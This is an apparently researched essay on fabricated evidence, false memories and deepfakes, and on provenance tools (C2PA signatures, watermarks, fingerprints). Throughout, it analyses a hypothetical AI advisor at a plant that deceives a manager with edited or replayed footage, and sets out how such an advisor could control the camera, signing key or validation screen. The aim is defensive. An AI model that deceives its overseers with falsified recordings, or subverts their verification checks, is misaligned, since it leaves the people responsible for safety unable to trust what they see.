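Wade, Green and Nash (2010), in *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?*, used the same game to test whether people would falsely accuse someone else. Sixty people each played beside a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Later the experimenter claimed the partner had cheated and asked the participants to sign a witness statement, but only if they had seen the cheating. A third watched a doctored clip of the partner cheating, a third heard that such a video existed, and a third heard only the accusation.

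The University of Warwick's press release *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts* reports that nearly 40% of those who saw the clip signed at the first request and another 10% at the second. It gives 10% for those who heard about a video and about 5% for the rest. According to the paper's own summary, people who saw the clip were three times as likely to sign as the others. The two accounts probably differ because of the second request. A later paper by the same group puts the overall signing rate at 28%, or about 17 people. If ten of them had seen the clip, seven of the other 40 participants signed, about a third of the rate among viewers.

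The press release said almost half the viewers were prepared to believe the video over what they had seen, but signatures alone can't establish that, because a person may sign out of trust in the experimenter. Wright, Nash and Wade (2015), in *Encouraging eyewitnesses to falsely corroborate allegations*, repeated the experiment with 72 students and staff and also recorded waiting-room conversations. Thirty-eight signed, but only seven of them invented details of the cheating, such as noticing the partner scoop up money. Some of those seven had never seen a clip.

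The repetition confirmed that a doctored clip makes people more likely to sign, roughly tripling the odds. The odds were also about three times higher when the experimenter was friendly than when she was cold. She made friendly small talk with half the participants before the game, and turned away from the others and answered them in monosyllables. Since nobody met a neutral experimenter, the difference could come from the warmth, the coldness or both. At the first request, friendliness helped most when there was no clip and added little when there was one. An AI advisor that has been friendly for months might likewise need less evidence to persuade the manager, although the friendliness in this experiment came from a person.

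### Photographs edited by AI

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested AI editing on 200 Americans. The participants looked at 24 photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then saw one of four versions of the set. One group saw the same photographs again. A second group saw the set after Adobe's AI tools had changed 12 of the photographs, for example by altering a woman's expression, adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. The other two groups saw five-second videos that an AI model had made from the original or the edited photographs.

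The participants then answered a question about each original photograph, such as whether the bride had been smiling. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The table covers the 12 photographs that had an edited version.

| What people saw the second time | Wrong answers | Right answers | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original photographs | 18.9% | 66.2% | 4.5 |
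| AI videos of the originals | 23.7% | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% | 5.4 |

People who saw videos made from the edited photographs got 4.6 of the 12 questions wrong on average, compared with 2.3 for people who saw the originals twice. The groups did about equally well on the 12 unedited photographs, so they were comparable. Editing clearly increased errors, but it is less certain that turning the edited photographs into videos increased them further. Right answers fell significantly with video, but the paper does not report the rise in wrong answers as significant.

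The participants knew the pictures were altered, because the introduction said that the second set was a filtered version of the first and a label marked the pictures as AI-enhanced. These warnings didn't prevent the errors, but every group saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether the label reduced them. People who distrusted the media didn't make significantly fewer errors than others, and neither did people who knew AI filters well.

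### What counts as a false memory

Pataranutaporn and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a false memory. Some of those answers were surely guesses, since people who saw the originals twice also got 19% wrong. Others may have been accurate memories of the wrong picture. Someone who sees two nearly identical wedding photographs within a few minutes may clearly remember the smile but forget which photograph showed it. Psychologists call this a source-monitoring error, because the person attributes a mental image to the wrong source.

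For the manager, such an error could matter as much as an invented memory. Suppose she sees a stain under the tank as she walks past on Monday, and on Wednesday the advisor shows her edited footage of Monday with a clean floor. If she later thinks she saw a clean floor on her walk, she has lost the one observation that didn't come through the advisor. But the experiment tested memory of photographs on a screen, and she may remember a place she walked through more strongly.

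Researchers have argued for years about how to count false memories. In a typical older study, a parent supplies true stories from a participant's childhood, and the researchers add a false one, such as getting lost in a shopping mall. They then encourage the participant to recall it over two or three interviews. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, notes that these studies do not systematically measure belief beforehand. *False Memories and Free Speech* defends an estimate that, on average, 15% of participants in such studies appeared to develop full false memories. Other researchers re-rated the transcripts of eight studies and placed 11% of participants in their strictest category and a further 9% in the next.

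*Current state of 'lost in the mall'* describes an experiment by Shaw and Porter that found a much higher rate. Interviewers falsely told students that they had committed a crime in their early teens, and 70% of those students reported detailed memories of committing it. The interviewers used social pressure and guided imagery over three weekly sessions. Comparing such different rates requires knowing how hard the interviewers pushed and what the researchers counted as a memory.

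In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) told 436 people about film remakes, some of which didn't exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Each person read a short description of every film and watched clips for half of them. The clips for the invented films were deepfakes. On average, 49% of people "remembered" an invented remake, but this figure uses a very generous definition that also counts anyone who said they had heard of the remake without having seen any of it. After the researchers revealed that some of the films were fake, people rated how real each one seemed, on a scale where 100 meant definitely real. They gave the invented remakes 30 and the genuine ones 66.

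### Whether video does more than words

Murphy's comparison between clips and descriptions is more useful than the 49% figure because the same definition applied to both groups. Seeing a clip instead of reading a description made no significant difference for any of the films. For *The Matrix*, 39% of those who saw the deepfake remembered the remake, compared with 45% of those who only read about it. Murphy and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on an invented childhood balloon ride, in which a written story misled 80% of people and a doctored photograph misled 50%. A written story may leave more to the imagination, and people can later mistake what they imagined for a memory.

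*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found that only six had compared deepfakes with another format. Two of the six found that deepfakes created no more false memories than text, two found them no more credible than text, and two found them more credible and vivid. The other 16 studies couldn't show whether any effect came from the video format or just from the claim in the video.

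Yet among the students whom Nash and Wade accused of three slips, seeing the clip raised the number who were convinced from two to 11. This may be because video adds most when the claim is hard to believe. A remake of a famous film is plausible from a one-line description, and so was a single slip in the gambling game, but three slips were harder to believe. If so, an advisor could mislead the manager on an ordinary evening with the words "tank farm normal", since she expects the tank to be fine. False footage would become useful once she had smelled something or taken a worried call from the night shift.

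### After a warning

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether people ignore what a video shows when they know that it is fake. In the fullest of its three experiments, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret, admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a version with another actor's face swapped in. Before the video, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. After watching, participants rated whether the official was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 for "impossible to say".

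| Warning before the video | Average guilt rating, deepfake | Average guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A control group watched the real video with noise covering the confession, and gave an average rating of −0.29. Compared with that group, the deepfake without a warning raised the rating by 2.43 points, as much as the real confession did. The specific warning removed a little over 60% of that effect. The rest remained even among people who said they believed the warning.

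The general warning lowered guilt ratings for the deepfake almost as much as the specific warning did, although people who received it were far less sure that the video was fake. It also made them less willing to rely on the real confession. A permanent notice about deepfakes on all of a plant's screens might therefore weaken the manager's response to real footage of a leak.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the effect may also have remained because the official was fictional and participants knew only what they learned about him in the experiment. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, regardless of the label. In real life, people would also ask who made a proven fake and why, which could count in the accused person's favour.

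Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tried to make the test more natural in a larger experiment, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. They gave 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a hit-and-run crash. Four of the five groups then watched a deepfake in which a woman on a podcast named a local politician as the driver. The researchers asked about his guilt after several other questions, to make the purpose less obvious. A warning lowered the guilt scores, but they stayed above those of people who had only read the account. The warning said that the content was "likely to be false", so a little remaining suspicion was not unreasonable. The group without a video had also never come across the accusation, so some of the difference may come from the accusation itself.

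The researchers expected a foreign accent to make the witness less convincing, because earlier work had found a bias against such speakers. They gave her a British accent in one version and an Indian accent in the other, but the Indian accent produced slightly higher guilt scores. One explanation they offer is that British listeners notice the flaws of an artificial voice more easily in a familiar accent.

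### Radiologists and altered scans

None of these participants had special skill in what they were judging. *CT-GAN*, a 2019 paper by Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, tested whether experts do better with images they read for a living. The researchers built software of the same name to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists read a mixture of altered and authentic scans without knowing that any were altered. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases with an added tumour, and judged 94% of the patients whose tumours the software had removed to be healthy.

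When the researchers warned them about the attack and gave them more scans, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the cases with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. The warning helped much more with additions, perhaps because a suspicious reader can examine a false tumour, while a removed one leaves only healthy-looking tissue. The manager would face the harder task, since an advisor hiding a leak would remove the puddle.

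The experiment tested only three radiologists, and the software is now seven years old, so the exact percentages may not hold for other radiologists or newer software. The radiologists' training didn't protect them, because they had learned to interpret scans on the assumption that the scanner and the hospital's network had delivered them intact.

### Displays that alter the surroundings

The frame around a photograph or scan reminds the viewer that it came from a device. A headset that mixes virtual objects into the wearer's view of a room removes that reminder. Rosenberg traces the effect to distal attribution, the mental process that lets a hiker feel mud through a walking stick. This process sometimes goes wrong even without a computer. In a car wash, Rosenberg often feels his parked car roll forward as the brushes move past the windows. He sees movement but his sense of balance doesn't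 detect any, and his brain resolves the conflict using memories of driving.

Rosenberg helped develop an early system of this kind at a US Air Force laboratory between 1991 and 1994. From that work he derives four conditions for a virtual object to seem real. It must stay in the right place in three dimensions, the wearer must be able to handle it naturally, it must interact properly with real objects, and what the wearer sees, hears and feels must happen together. A virtual book that sinks into a real desk breaks the third condition. If the software stops the image of the book at the surface while the wearer's hand keeps moving, the book's position no longer matches the hand's, and the illusion may also fail.

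The list does not include sharp pictures. A dim virtual room with barely visible furniture seems entirely real until someone walks into a table and their leg passes through it. A false view of the plant might fail in the same way. If the manager toured the site in a headset that showed a dry floor in place of the puddle, crude graphics might be good enough while she stood still, but the illusion could break when she stepped in the puddle and her boot slipped.

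Fewer experiments have tested whether a false object changes what people do than whether it feels present. In *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks in Mixed Reality*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) had 21 people do simple tasks in a headset while the software interfered with what they saw, what they heard or their awareness of their surroundings. The interference affected their performance, and some effects carried over into later tasks without interference. Participants invented their own defences, which sometimes backfired.

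*The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (Tseng, Bonnail and colleagues, 2022) examines how virtual reality could put users in physical danger. Some virtual reality software slightly rotates the scene as people walk, so that they follow a curve in a small room while feeling that they are walking straight. The researchers held design workshops on how someone could abuse such techniques, and built two applications to demonstrate that the techniques could steer a user towards harm. These demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. A later study by Bonnail and others, cited by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, confirmed that people sometimes confuse memories of virtual reality with memories of real events.

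Rosenberg's warnings go well beyond these measurements. He predicts that advertisers will place virtual products and people in the street. In his most detailed example, a man in a café overhears a virtual couple at the next table praising their new car. The software changes the subject of their conversation according to the man's pupils, breathing and expression. Rosenberg also imagines a city that hides homeless camps behind virtual construction fences, and he expects similar methods to be used for propaganda.

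Rosenberg reports no experiment in which people mistook a virtual couple for real customers or changed a purchase or a vote because of one. In the example, the software must create convincing people, read the man's reactions correctly and use them to persuade him, and each step could fail. Rosenberg proposes that regulators require virtual advertisements to be visibly different from real objects, and that they ban systems that adjust their persuasion to a person's reactions in real time.

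### Doubt about authentic video, and months of use

False images could also affect people who are never fooled by one. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) describes an MIT Media Lab study with 100 people. One group first watched videos clearly disclosed as AI-generated, while the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Those who had started with AI-generated videos doubted the authenticity of the later videos more, had less confidence in their own judgements and felt less socially connected.

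Some extra doubt may be sensible where generated videos have just appeared, but it would become a problem if it led people to reject genuine recordings. It could also help anyone who wanted to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The study measured how people felt about videos soon after seeing others, so it doesn't show how they would act on footage that mattered to them. A manager who had watched a few generated training videos might hesitate over a real picture of a leak, or she might send someone to check.

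The delays in these experiments were short. Wright and colleagues waited about four hours between the game and the accusation, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues waited minutes. All 22 deepfake studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed measured effects immediately. Ching and colleagues point out that effects can also grow with time. In the sleeper effect, people remember a message but forget why they discounted it. For example, a manager who learned in March that a clip of a clean floor was false might remember the clean floor in June but forget that the clip was false.

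Using one advisor for months could strengthen or weaken these effects. Pataranutaporn and colleagues expect repeated exposure to strengthen false memories, as it has in earlier research. But the manager would also have more chances to catch the advisor in a mistake than people had in a single session. The number of chances would depend on how often she saw the plant by other means, which the laboratory studies didn't vary.

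Ethical rules make such a study difficult. Nash and Wade could not deceive their students about the supposed cheating for long, and told them the truth before anyone went home. A more acceptable design might give volunteers an advisor for several months, warn them at the start that some of its footage will be false, and record how often they check the footage against a source of their own. The warning would make them more alert than the manager, so the results would probably underestimate her risk.

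## Tests of signed recordings, watermarks and fingerprints

People and software both miss many fakes, so some companies now try to certify genuine recordings instead. In their report for Microsoft, Young and colleagues expect attention to move from spotting AI content to validating what is real. One clear advantage of certification is that better video generators, which make fakes harder to detect, don't help anyone forge a digital signature.

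The main standard is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates support it. Microsoft co-founded the coalition in 2021 and so has a stake in the standard's success, though Young and colleagues are frank about its weaknesses.

### A photograph from camera to screen

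Suppose a safety inspector photographs a corroded valve at the plant with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera's software creates a manifest, a list of statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the time and whether AI played any part. It adds a hash of the picture, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. It then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate identifying the signer. Only someone with the private key can make a signature that passes this check.

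A colleague then crops and brightens the photograph, so its hash no longer matches the one the camera signed. If the editing program supports C2PA, it writes a new manifest that records both changes and refers to the camera's manifest, then signs the result with its own key. If the program doesn't support C2PA, a validation tool can still use the mismatch to report that the file was changed, but not what was changed.

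When the manager opens the photograph, her validation tool looks for a signed manifest. It checks the signature and confirms that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted ones. Then it recomputes the photograph's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If everything matches, she knows that someone with the signer's key signed the manifest and that nobody has changed it or the picture since.

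She doesn't know whether the inspector photographed the right valve, or whether he painted the rust on. The manifest may also contain false statements, because a signature protects whatever the signer put there. People can add manifests to old files too, and give them any history they choose. How much she should believe therefore depends on how far she trusts the signer.

Lists of trusted signers help with this. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* describes a list of verified news publishers kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council. But a signature can expose the signer to retaliation, so Microsoft's cryptographers are working on ways to verify a recording without revealing who signed it. Until such methods are common, a night-shift worker who films a leak against orders may have good reason to send the manager an unsigned video.

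A manifest's main weakness is that it is easy to lose. A screenshot of the inspector's photograph, for example, is a new picture with no manifest. The icon that indicates signed content is no protection either, since anyone can paste it onto an unsigned picture.

### Marks inside the picture

An imperceptible watermark survives a screenshot better because it is part of the picture. An encoder changes the pixels slightly in a secret pattern, and a matching decoder checks for that pattern.

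In a simple watermark, the encoder picks half the pixels at random, makes them one brightness level lighter and makes the rest one level darker. The decoder subtracts the average brightness of the darkened half from that of the lightened half. In a picture of a million pixels whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, the difference is about 2 with the mark and 0 without it, give or take 0.1, so the decoder will almost never be wrong. If someone crops the picture to 10,000 pixels, the difference is still 2 or 0, but give or take 1, so mistakes become common. Real watermarks are more elaborate and usually carry an identification number, but detecting them is probabilistic in the same way.

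Developers can make a watermark robust, so that it survives ordinary handling, or fragile, so that even mild changes destroy it. A broken fragile mark is a sign of tampering. Robust marks are better for tracing a file's source, but Young and colleagues expect that skilled attackers can remove even the best ones. They cite research in which attackers removed marks almost perfectly with little loss of picture or sound quality. Attackers can also forge a mark, so that the decoder finds a valid number that belongs to another picture.

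Keeping the decoder secret makes both attacks harder, but the public then has to trust its owner to report the result truthfully. Attackers can practise on a public decoder. Young and colleagues recommend adding extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before releasing a decoder.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint adds nothing to the file, because its identifier is stored in a separate database. C2PA's own hash is "hard", meaning it matches only an exact copy. Fingerprinting systems often use "soft" hashes, which stay the same or nearly the same after small changes such as recompression.

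One way to make a soft hash is to divide a frame into 64 squares and record whether each is lighter or darker than the frame's average, which gives a fingerprint of 64 binary digits. In a high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each square has 32,400 pixels. Suppose a puddle under the tank covers 2,400 pixels of one square and is 50 brightness levels darker than the floor. Removing the puddle from the image makes that square about 3.7 levels lighter on average. The fingerprint doesn't change unless the square was already that close to the frame's average.

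This tolerance helps find copies of known illegal images, which people often resize or recompress. It is a defect for the manager, because the difference between a leak and no leak may be too small to register. Two different pictures can also have the same soft hash, by accident or because someone made them match, so Young and colleagues want a person to review important matches. That requires storing more than the hashes, which gets expensive for video.

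### Sixty combinations of results

Since each method fails in its own way, Young and colleagues worked out what a validation tool could conclude from all of them together. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure online service generates the picture, signs it, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint, and both the watermark and the fingerprint lead to a stored copy of the manifest. They found that attacks and errors could produce 60 combinations of results.

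| Confidence in the result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| High | 20 |
| Low | 10 |
| Lowest | 18 |
| No conclusion possible | 12 |

In 16 of the 20 high-confidence combinations, the file still has its manifest and the hash matches. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match the picture, but the watermark leads to a stored copy of the manifest whose hash does match. These four support linking signatures with watermarks, because the watermark recovers the manifest when a website removes it but leaves the picture unchanged. No combination reaches high confidence through the fingerprint alone.

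The link helps less if the website also shrinks the picture. The watermark may survive and still lead to the right manifest, but the hash no longer matches, so the tool can't distinguish a resized picture from one with the puddle removed. Young and colleagues rate that result as low confidence and advise against showing it to the public.

Young and colleagues reasoned through possible cases instead of testing a sample of files, so the proportions in the table don't show how often each case occurs. They don't consider their list of cases exhaustive. They also expect most files to carry no usable certification until C2PA is more widespread, so a third of the combinations may cover a very small share of what people see.

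Their procedure also stops as soon as an attached manifest validates, without checking the watermark or the fingerprint. In two of the 16 combinations, the fingerprint would have led to a manifest with a different hash. The file could be an innocent edit that someone properly signed again or an altered copy that an attacker signed with a stolen key, and the tool would report high confidence in both cases.

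### Attacks that reverse the label

Young and colleagues sort attacks into three categories by their effect. Misattribution makes a file appear to come from someone who didn't make it, makes a real recording look synthetic, or makes a synthetic one look real. Removal leaves a file with no history. Denial of service disables the validation service, perhaps just before someone releases a false story that people would want to check.

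They are most concerned about reversal attacks, in which misattribution makes real content look fake or fake content look real. Suppose someone wants to discredit the photograph of the corroded valve. If they use an AI tool to retouch a patch of sky, the new manifest will truthfully record that AI changed the picture. A crude validation tool shows only an "AI" label, and people may dismiss the corrosion as invented. A better tool would show the original photograph next to the edited one and outline the patch of sky, so the manager could see that the edit didn't change the valve.

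In the opposite attack, an attacker gives a generated picture a valid signature and a statement that a camera took it. A validation tool can catch this if someone has reported the misused certificate and the list of trusted signers is up to date. Otherwise, the tool will confirm the false statement. The report also describes a real photograph with a false date, which could make an old leak look new or a new one look old. Many cameras record the date in metadata that nobody signs and anyone can edit, so Young and colleagues want validation tools to keep such data separate from signed data.

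They illustrate these attacks with mock-ups of what a user would see, and leave studying how real users respond to later research. Their main recommendation is to show the public only high-confidence results and reserve weaker evidence for forensic specialists. This avoids misleading labels but leaves most files without a result. As signed media becomes more common, people may start to doubt unsigned media, including genuine footage of human rights abuses from places where nobody has a camera that can sign recordings.

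Signatures and watermarks also don't help detect a fake from an open model that adds neither. Young and colleagues would keep AI-based detectors as a last line of defence for such cases. They guess that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, far better than the off-the-shelf detectors in earlier tests. In one experiment, training a detector on manipulated images cut an attack's success rate from 41% to 2%.

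They also describe a paradox in which a good detector's errors do the most damage because people trust it. Each error does more damage, but the total damage isn't necessarily greater. If a detector misses 30 of 100 fakes and people believe half of what it clears, 15 fakes succeed. If a better one misses five and people believe everything it clears, five succeed. The paradox matters more when an adversary can keep trying until a fake passes, because the better detector's main effect is then to make people believe the fake.

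### Why an ordinary camera is not enough

The 20 high-confidence results depend on secure online signing. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device, such as a camera, can't provide high confidence. The administrators of a signing service have a motive to keep it trustworthy and many layers of security to help them do so. The owner of an ordinary computer can usually replace any program on it, including the one that writes the manifests.

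Protecting the private key solves only part of this problem. Hardware can stop a thief from copying the key but still let an unauthorized program on the same device use it. That program could then put a valid signature on a false manifest.

The remedy is a secure enclave, a part of the hardware isolated from the device's other software and from its owner. The enclave has to contain both the key and the program that writes the manifest. The picture also has to get from the sensor to the enclave without passing through anything that could change it, which Young and colleagues consider one of the harder problems.

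Phones are the easiest devices to secure, because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has broken into the system and can confirm that the expected program is running. Personal computers are the hardest, since their owners normally have full control. Expensive cameras may have secure chips, but cheap ones often don't. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets a certificate record how secure the signing device is, but as of January 2026 there was no guidance on how validation tools should show this to users.

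### The Nikon Z6III

A few months before the Microsoft report, a professional camera had shown that a manifest can have a valid signature and still be false. In August 2025 Nikon released firmware 2.00 for its Z6III, which added a C2PA function. Owners requested a certificate through Nikon's online service and loaded it into the camera.

Within weeks, a Z6III owner named Adam Horshack found that the camera's software would accept a picture the camera had not taken and sign it as genuine. He didn't have to break the cryptography, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out.

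Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. In a notice quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), it confirmed a problem and apologized but didn't identify the flaw. The suspension prevented owners from getting new certificates but didn't affect certificates already in cameras. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later got a valid signature for an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

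Nikon then told users it would revoke every certificate it had issued, in a notice reproduced by Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, the company said photographers could no longer use the credentials on affected images as proof of provenance. This included images that the cameras really had taken. Horshack's pictures were demonstrations, but a signature from a flawed camera looks the same whether the picture is true or false, so Nikon couldn't invalidate only the signatures on false pictures.

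Revoking a certificate works only if whoever checks it knows it has been revoked. According to Nikon's manual, a camera that hasn't connected to the online service since its certificate was revoked will still display the certificate as valid. The owner could discover the revocation by trying to validate a photograph elsewhere.

### If the advisor runs the camera, the key or the screen

The Z6III's flaw did not involve an AI system, but the plant's advisor could be in a stronger position than Horshack was. How much the manager can still rely on a signature depends on which parts of the process the advisor controls.

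| What the advisor controls | What the manager can still rely on | What the advisor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The camera, but not a sealed signing chip connected directly to the sensor | This sensor recorded this picture, and nobody has changed it since | Turn the camera away, stage the scene or withhold recordings |
| The signing key | Nobody without the key has changed the file since the advisor signed it | Sign false footage, or old footage with a new date |
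| The validation screen | The signature itself, if she checks the file on another device | Show "valid" for any file |

A sealed chip offers the best protection, especially if it contains a clock that the advisor can't set. If the advisor then replayed last Tuesday's quiet footage, the signed time would show that the footage was old. If the advisor controls the clock, the manager would need another way to check that the footage is new, such as a random challenge. The chip also needs a direct connection to the sensor, because if the pictures pass through the advisor first, the chip will sign whatever the advisor sends it. Signing also can't reveal a leak on the far side of the tank if the advisor has pointed the camera at the near side.

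If the advisor holds the key, signatures still protect the footage from other people. A contractor who edits the archive to hide a botched repair will break the signature. The manager can also limit the advisor itself if she acts early, for example by making it send the hash of each day's footage to the plant's insurer at midnight. The hash reveals nothing about the pictures, but if she asks about Monday's footage on Wednesday, the advisor can no longer replace it. The advisor can still falsify the footage on Monday, before it knows what she will ask, but this is harder because the false recording has to fit facts that nobody has discovered yet.

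An AI system can do the most damage by controlling the screen, but Young and colleagues give this less attention in the Microsoft report. They recognize that someone could intercept a validation result and change it. But they consider checking signatures on a user's own device less of a problem than making them there, because owners who interfered with the check would only "be attacking themselves". At the plant, the advisor administers the manager's screens, so the advisor would be attacking her. She needs to check the file on a phone or computer that the advisor has never managed, using a list of trusted signers that also comes from outside the advisor's systems.

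Watermarks are less useful because they mostly identify generated content, and an AI advisor that runs the generator may be able to leave the mark out. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that footage is real. An outside database of fingerprints would expose an advisor that replaced one day's footage with footage from a very different day. It might not expose a small edit, such as removing a puddle, or a swap between two quiet nights that look the same.

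### What platforms do with the data

Recordings from outside the plant, such as a neighbour's video of smoke, usually reach the manager through a social media platform. Young and colleagues report that some platforms remove metadata when people upload files. They also show how five platforms displayed a picture that was made with Microsoft's AI image tool and had its credentials attached. LinkedIn showed the C2PA icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the person posting had opted in, which someone trying to deceive would not do.

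The comparison used only one picture and covered what viewers see, which can differ from what stays in the file. To find out whether platforms keep the data, someone would have to upload many signed photographs and videos, download them and validate the copies. The result could change whenever a platform alters how it compresses files.

### Marking and provenance laws

Lawmakers have begun to require measures that companies had been taking voluntarily. Young and colleagues listed the main dates in January 2026, but some of the rules have changed since.

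| Duty | Date in the Microsoft report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: machine-readable marks on generated content | August 2026 | In force since 2 August for new systems and 2 December for older ones |
| California: hidden marks and a free checking tool from AI providers | August 2026 | In force since 2 August, with major changes on 30 September |
| California: provenance data on large platforms | January 2027 | Still 1 January 2027, with revised duties |
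| California: provenance option in new cameras and recorders | January 2028 | 1 January 2028 under the 2025 law |

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a way that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* explains that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. That extension has ended, so older and newer systems now have the same duty. Other parts of the Act were delayed much longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), obligations for many high-risk AI systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies that break the marking rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

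When California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August, it applied to providers with more than a million monthly users and required them to offer both a visible and a hidden label. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 rewrote these rules on 30 September with immediate effect. It removed the size threshold, so the Act now covers any generative system that is publicly accessible in California, with a few exemptions. It also dropped the requirement for a visible label but kept the hidden one, which must identify the provider, the system and the time. Providers must also offer a free tool that checks for these disclosures, which replaces the earlier "AI detection tool".

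The hidden label must still be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues criticized this standard before the change, because skilled attackers can remove even the best watermarks. How strict the rule is will probably depend on what counts as "technically feasible".

A companion law, AB 2713, revises what large platforms must do from 1 January 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) requires them to look for provenance data, tell users whether it identifies content as generated or captured by a camera, and let users inspect it. They must not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is technically feasible. But the law accepts data in any widely adopted format from an established standards body. Young and colleagues had warned that such wording could cover ordinary metadata that anyone can edit, and that platforms might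 then show users false information that looks official. The revised law still doesn't distinguish signed from unsigned data.

These laws would help the manager with some videos from outside, but much less with her own screens. California's rules for providers would not apply to a private advisor at a plant, because it is not publicly accessible, but they would apply to a public generator that the advisor used. An intruder with an open model could ignore the rules. Last Tuesday's footage of the tank would need no mark under either law, because a real camera recorded it. To catch a replay, she would need a camera that signs the time of capture. California's law doesn't require manufacturers to offer provenance data until 2028, and then only in new devices.

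## Real cases of faked, altered and wrongly doubted recordings

Most recordings still reach people without a signed history, so anyone who doubts one has to check it some other way. News reports and court documents describe how people did this in four cases since 2024. Two involved fake video made to steal money or win a lawsuit. In the third, someone tried to sharpen a picture, and the process probably added a gun that wasn't there. In the fourth, an expert spent hours checking a video because so many others like it were fake. None of the cases involved an AI system that misled people on its own initiative.

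### A video call with invented colleagues

Early in 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call and saw the finance chief and several other colleagues, all of them deepfakes. Dezeen reports that he then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). The South China Morning Post reports that the city's police had not seen a fake video conference in such a scheme before.

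The employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office. According to Fortune (2024), the company began its own inquiry about a week after the first message. Arup's computer systems remained secure, as Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* notes, so its security staff had no break-in to detect.

Head office was outside the channel because the fraudsters could not control what it told him. The video call must have looked like a check on the message, but the same people were behind both. For the same reason, the several familiar faces on the call added very little proof that it was real, just as three videos from one contractor are hardly better evidence than one. If he had telephoned head office before the first transfer, he would probably have saved the money.

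### A phone that became a gun

In January 2026 Border Patrol officers in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached them with a 9 mm handgun. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) reports that videos from several angles show him holding a phone. He did have a gun, but authenticated footage shows an agent removing it from his belt holster.

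An image soon spread online in which the object in his right hand looks like a handgun. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, reports that an AI tool made this crisp picture from an extremely blurry still from one of the videos, inventing details and leaving one officer without a head.

A tool of this kind has to invent most of the detail it adds. If it makes a picture four times as wide and four times as high, it must supply 16 pixels for each original one, and the original determines little more than their average. A great many sharp pictures would shrink to the same blurry one, and the software produces one that resembles its training data. A dark object in a hand could come out as a phone, a wallet or a gun. Whoever used the tool on the Pretti still may have wanted only a clearer view. Briceño mentions another shooting that month, after which people asked Grok to reveal a federal agent's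 face and got a picture of someone else.

The image misled people on opposite sides of the argument. Some users cited it as proof that Pretti had been holding a weapon. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing, and his office later told AFP that staff hadn't realised it had been edited (*'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate*, 2026).

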